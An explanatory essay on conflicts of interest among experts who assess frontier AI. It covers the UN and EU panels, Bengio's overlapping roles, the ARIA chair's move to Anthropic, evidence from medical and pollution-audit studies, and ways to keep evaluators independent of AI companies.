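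### What the public can check

An organisation can require members to disclose their interests without making those disclosures public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the UN panel in July 2026 for publishing no declarations by individual members (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They compared its practice with that of three other bodies, and the AI Act allows a fourth comparison.

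| Body | How it handles members' interests |
|---|---|
| EU scientific panel on AI | Bars ties to AI providers and requires members to publish declarations |
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes individual declarations in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| UN climate panel | Keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them |
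| UN scientific panel on AI | Collects declarations, but had published none by July 2026 |

On 25 September, four days after the panel's assessment of OpenAI, the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). The investigation reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". The UN's FAQ, written before the dispute, describes disclosure and members' service in a personal capacity as the safeguards of the panel's impartiality.

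The UN may already have found and dealt with an acknowledged conflict. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed measures including recusal (standing aside from a decision). But without published declarations, outsiders can't tell which members had conflicts or what they stood aside from.

It is also hard to say whether a tie to a donor would make a member softer or harsher on AI companies. Some early backers of these companies also pay for research into AI's dangers, so their friends may be more alarmed about AI than other scientists are. The panel did criticize OpenAI, concluding that the company had neglected basic cybersecurity.

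Tucker and colleagues doubt that declarations alone would make the panel independent. Its preliminary report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are also the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They say readers can't tell whether this emphasis reflects a considered judgment or the panel's membership, though they don't question anyone's integrity. They also point out that the panel warned against relying on developers' tests of their own systems, then took much of its evidence on capabilities from developers. A panel whose members had no ties to AI companies would have the same problem if those companies produced most of its data.

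The five critics propose publishing how the panel chooses its priorities, what its members disagree about, and how much each donor gives and on what conditions. They also want a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules for recusal. The critics also have ties to the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, served on the UN body that recommended creating it. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel.

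### One expert in several posts

Few people are both technically distinguished and trusted by governments, so the same ones are invited onto many bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's, and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned, and joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute.

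The official notice of one contract largely confirms Kahl's account of how these roles overlap. In that notice, *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that it would give Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Quebec, a £720,000 contract without competition to employ the report's writers and other staff. It argued that the writers had to answer to the chair and that only Mila could arrange this. It also said it had prepared a conflicts assessment. Kahl says that when a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

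The second overlap involves the Alignment Project, which funds a project that Bengio leads at LawZero, his non-profit laboratory. Kahl reports that, according to an answer to the House of Lords in October 2026, the grant goes to LawZero and is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, and the advisory board has no say in choosing grants. The answer did not cover which interests the board's members had declared or whether anyone had stood aside. Advisers who never see the applications can still influence a fund by suggesting its priorities, but Kahl could not establish whether the board had done so before the first call for proposals.

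As Kahl says, none of this is evidence that Bengio did anything wrong. The weakness is that each institution checks only its own decision. A procurement officer reviews the contract and a grant panel reviews the applications, so nobody has to consider both together. Kahl wants each institution to consider a candidate's other posts where they affect the job it is offering, but doesn't want a global supervisor of experts.

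Overlapping membership also makes agreement between bodies less informative. If three panels reach the same conclusion about AI risk and one person helped write all three reports, a government has fewer than three independent opinions. Shared errors limit what a government gains from consulting more panels, just as they limit what a panel gains from adding members. Bengio may be right about the risks, but a government that wants to check his judgment has to ask people he hasn't worked with.

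### When standing aside is not enough

Recusal works well when a conflict of interest affects only a small part of someone's job. In 2026 the British government tried to use it for a much larger conflict. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Officials learned on 31 July that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. According to the science minister (McDonald, 2026), they agreed in August that he could stay as chair if he recused himself from decisions that might benefit the company and kept ARIA's information from being used to help it.

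Two days after the job was publicly announced, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned two days later but was to stay until 6 November for a handover. McDonald replied without saying when recusal stops being enough.

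Under the handover rules, Clifford had to avoid any discussion that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit by influencing the wider AI sector, and ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company while he was there. ARIA had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using these safeguards. A chair who must stay out of every decision that affects AI can't do much of the job at an agency that funds so much AI work, and could do even less at an AI safety body.

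### How ties affect decisions

Medical research has better evidence on conflicts of interest than AI does. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied about 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists score proposals. She treated an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Since good scientists attract more citations, she compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She estimated each proposal's quality from citations to papers the applicant published on the subject around that time, so she could include applicants who weren't funded.

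Each extra permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by about 2 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in the proposal's quality. But committees were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones when members knew the applicant's work. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants like strangers, the research they funded would have been 2 to 3 per cent worse, as measured by later citations, so the benefit of members' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

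Li's reviewers had an intellectual interest in their own fields, and most stood to gain no money from a particular decision. A company employee's position is closer to that of members with financial ties on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 of these committees' meetings in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006). At least one voter disclosed a financial tie at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of committee members stood aside. Some kinds of tie were weakly linked to votes for the drug. Excluding everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed the majority's verdict at any of them.

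Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covers nearly 1,400 members over 15 years. Members with ties only to the company that made the drug had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting for it. Those who sat on that company's advisory board but no competitor's had about five times the usual odds. A member who would otherwise vote for half of all drugs would vote for 60 per cent with the first kind of tie and 83 per cent with the second. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no detectable bias.

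These ties may not have caused the votes, since a doctor who already thinks well of a company's drugs is more likely to join its board. Neither study of the drug committees measured whether the votes were correct. But Pham-Kanter's results suggest that rules should distinguish between kinds of tie, because a consultant who has worked for several AI companies may be less partial than one who has worked only for the company under review.

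Averaging reviewers' estimates reduces their random errors but not a bias they share, so a shared bias does more harm on a panel than in a single reviewer. Suppose an insider's estimate of a model's danger has a typical random error of 2 and is 1.5 too low on average, while an outsider's has a typical random error of 3 and no bias. A single insider is more accurate than a single outsider, with an expected squared error of 6.25 against 9. The next table shows the expected squared error when five people average their estimates and their random errors are unrelated.

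| Insiders among the five members | Panel's expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 3.05 |

With these invented figures, one insider helps a little and five do considerable harm. The first insider adds so little that a panel could reasonably do without one for the sake of public trust. The panel can still invite company staff to give evidence and answer questions without a vote, as the drug committees do with manufacturers. This works only if the panel knows what to ask and the staff volunteer what it doesn't know to ask about.

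### Who pays the tester

A company can influence its evaluators without employing them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies hire the outside evaluators who test their models. The AI Office plans to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In its October 2026 report on the plan, the European Commission said evaluators should be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants in a July workshop suggested clarifying how to score financial and management independence.

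The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people who had tested such models or done influential work on AI governance. Some of them presumably want the work that the scores will help allocate. They know the practical difficulties best, but they may prefer rules that suit evaluators like themselves. The workshop did not cover the independence of the scientific panel, or of experts whom the Commission may appoint to test models on its behalf.

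How the AI Office combines scores for skill and independence could affect which evaluators it accepts. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for skill and 2 for independence, and another scores 6 for both. Adding the scores gives nearly equal totals of 11 and 12, but requiring at least 5 on each would rule out the first evaluator. A minimum seems safer, because a skilled tester who hides bad results is no better than an honest one who can't find them. But if the minimum is too high, companies may find nobody qualified, and the Code then allows them to go without an outside evaluator.

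Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies in the United States, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests why it matters who pays auditors. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, found that these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of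 the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a model's ability to deceive people. But a regulator could do something similar for AI by collecting fees from the companies and assigning evaluators itself. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests. The main obstacle is that some risks may have only two or three qualified evaluators, which leaves little room for random assignment.

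According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), California is considering a proposal that would require companies to accept independent third-party verifiers inside the company. The verifiers would check whether companies follow their safety frameworks and assess their safety evaluations. The four advisers on the state's proposals are Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state has not yet adopted the verifier proposal.

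A verifier based at the company could learn things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as which tests the staff abandoned and which results surprised them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. It has long limited their stay at one plant, to seven years in recent practice, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI verifiers would probably need shorter terms, and a government salary would remove their financial dependence on the company.

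### Access instead of employment

Former company staff have contributory expertise and no longer work for the companies being judged, but their knowledge of current models soon goes out of date. Some may also be less independent because they still own shares in their old employer. Someone who has never worked for a company but has spent two years testing each of its models before release may know more about the latest one than a researcher who left 18 months ago. If so, a body's right of access to models, test records and the people who built the models could matter as much as whom it hires.

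The UK AI Security Institute gets much of this access through goodwill. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate, included in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the institute has early access to models because developers respect it. An evaluator whose access depends on good relations has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if the company pays it nothing. The institute also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the funders of its Alignment Project, alongside governments and charities. The funding goes to research grants, not testing, but it gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with these companies.

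A law could remove some of this dependence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to demand access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The EU's AI Office already has powers to demand access, so its staff don't have to rely on companies' goodwill to get it.

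But legal powers are better for getting documents than for getting people to talk. The laser builders Collins studied had the published articles and still needed contact with someone whose laser worked. Company lawyers answering a formal request will probably say no more than they must, and will not pass on an engineer's hunch that a certain prompt makes the model behave oddly. An evaluation body therefore needs both the right to obtain records and regular technical contact, for example through joint testing with the company's engineers. It should be able to keep its right to records if that contact breaks down.

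### Whether contact breeds sympathy

People who spend years talking to a company's engineers may start to think like them. Collins and Evans's own theory gives this concern some support. Interactional expertise includes a community's unspoken assumptions, so an adviser who learns to talk like the engineers may also come to dismiss the same dangers they do. This can happen without any financial tie, so a declaration of interests would not reveal it.

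Familiarity may make inspectors more lenient. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, found that inspectors of factories supplying international brands reported fewer violations of labour standards when one of them had visited the factory before. Some factories may have improved between visits, although the researchers tried to allow for this. Familiarity doesn't always lead to leniency, however. In the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work.

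Rotation gives staff less time to develop sympathy for a company, but it also interrupts the contact that interactional expertise requires. A body could reduce this loss by moving its staff between companies instead of away from the industry. They would keep learning about current models, and Pham-Kanter's finding about members with ties to competitors gives some reason to expect less favouritism. But companies would worry about their secrets reaching rivals. The staff might also come to share assumptions common to the whole industry, so the body would still need some reviewers who have little contact with any company.

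In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio proposed a more drastic separation, urging people who care about safety to quit the leading laboratories. If many did, evaluation bodies would have many more independent candidates with recent contributory expertise. Bengio's own laboratory might hire some of them, so he has an interest in the outcome as well as reason to know how much such people are needed.

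The supply of current expertise would not last, because everyone who left the companies would begin to fall behind. Evaluators would also lose their best contacts inside the companies. The engineers who argued against launching Challenger worked for the firm that made its boosters, and nobody outside knew enough to make their case. Similar engineers at an AI company can help outsiders only if they can speak without ruining their careers. *Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, lists whistleblower protection among the gaps in British policy. Closing that gap would make it easier for such people to stay at their companies and still help evaluators.
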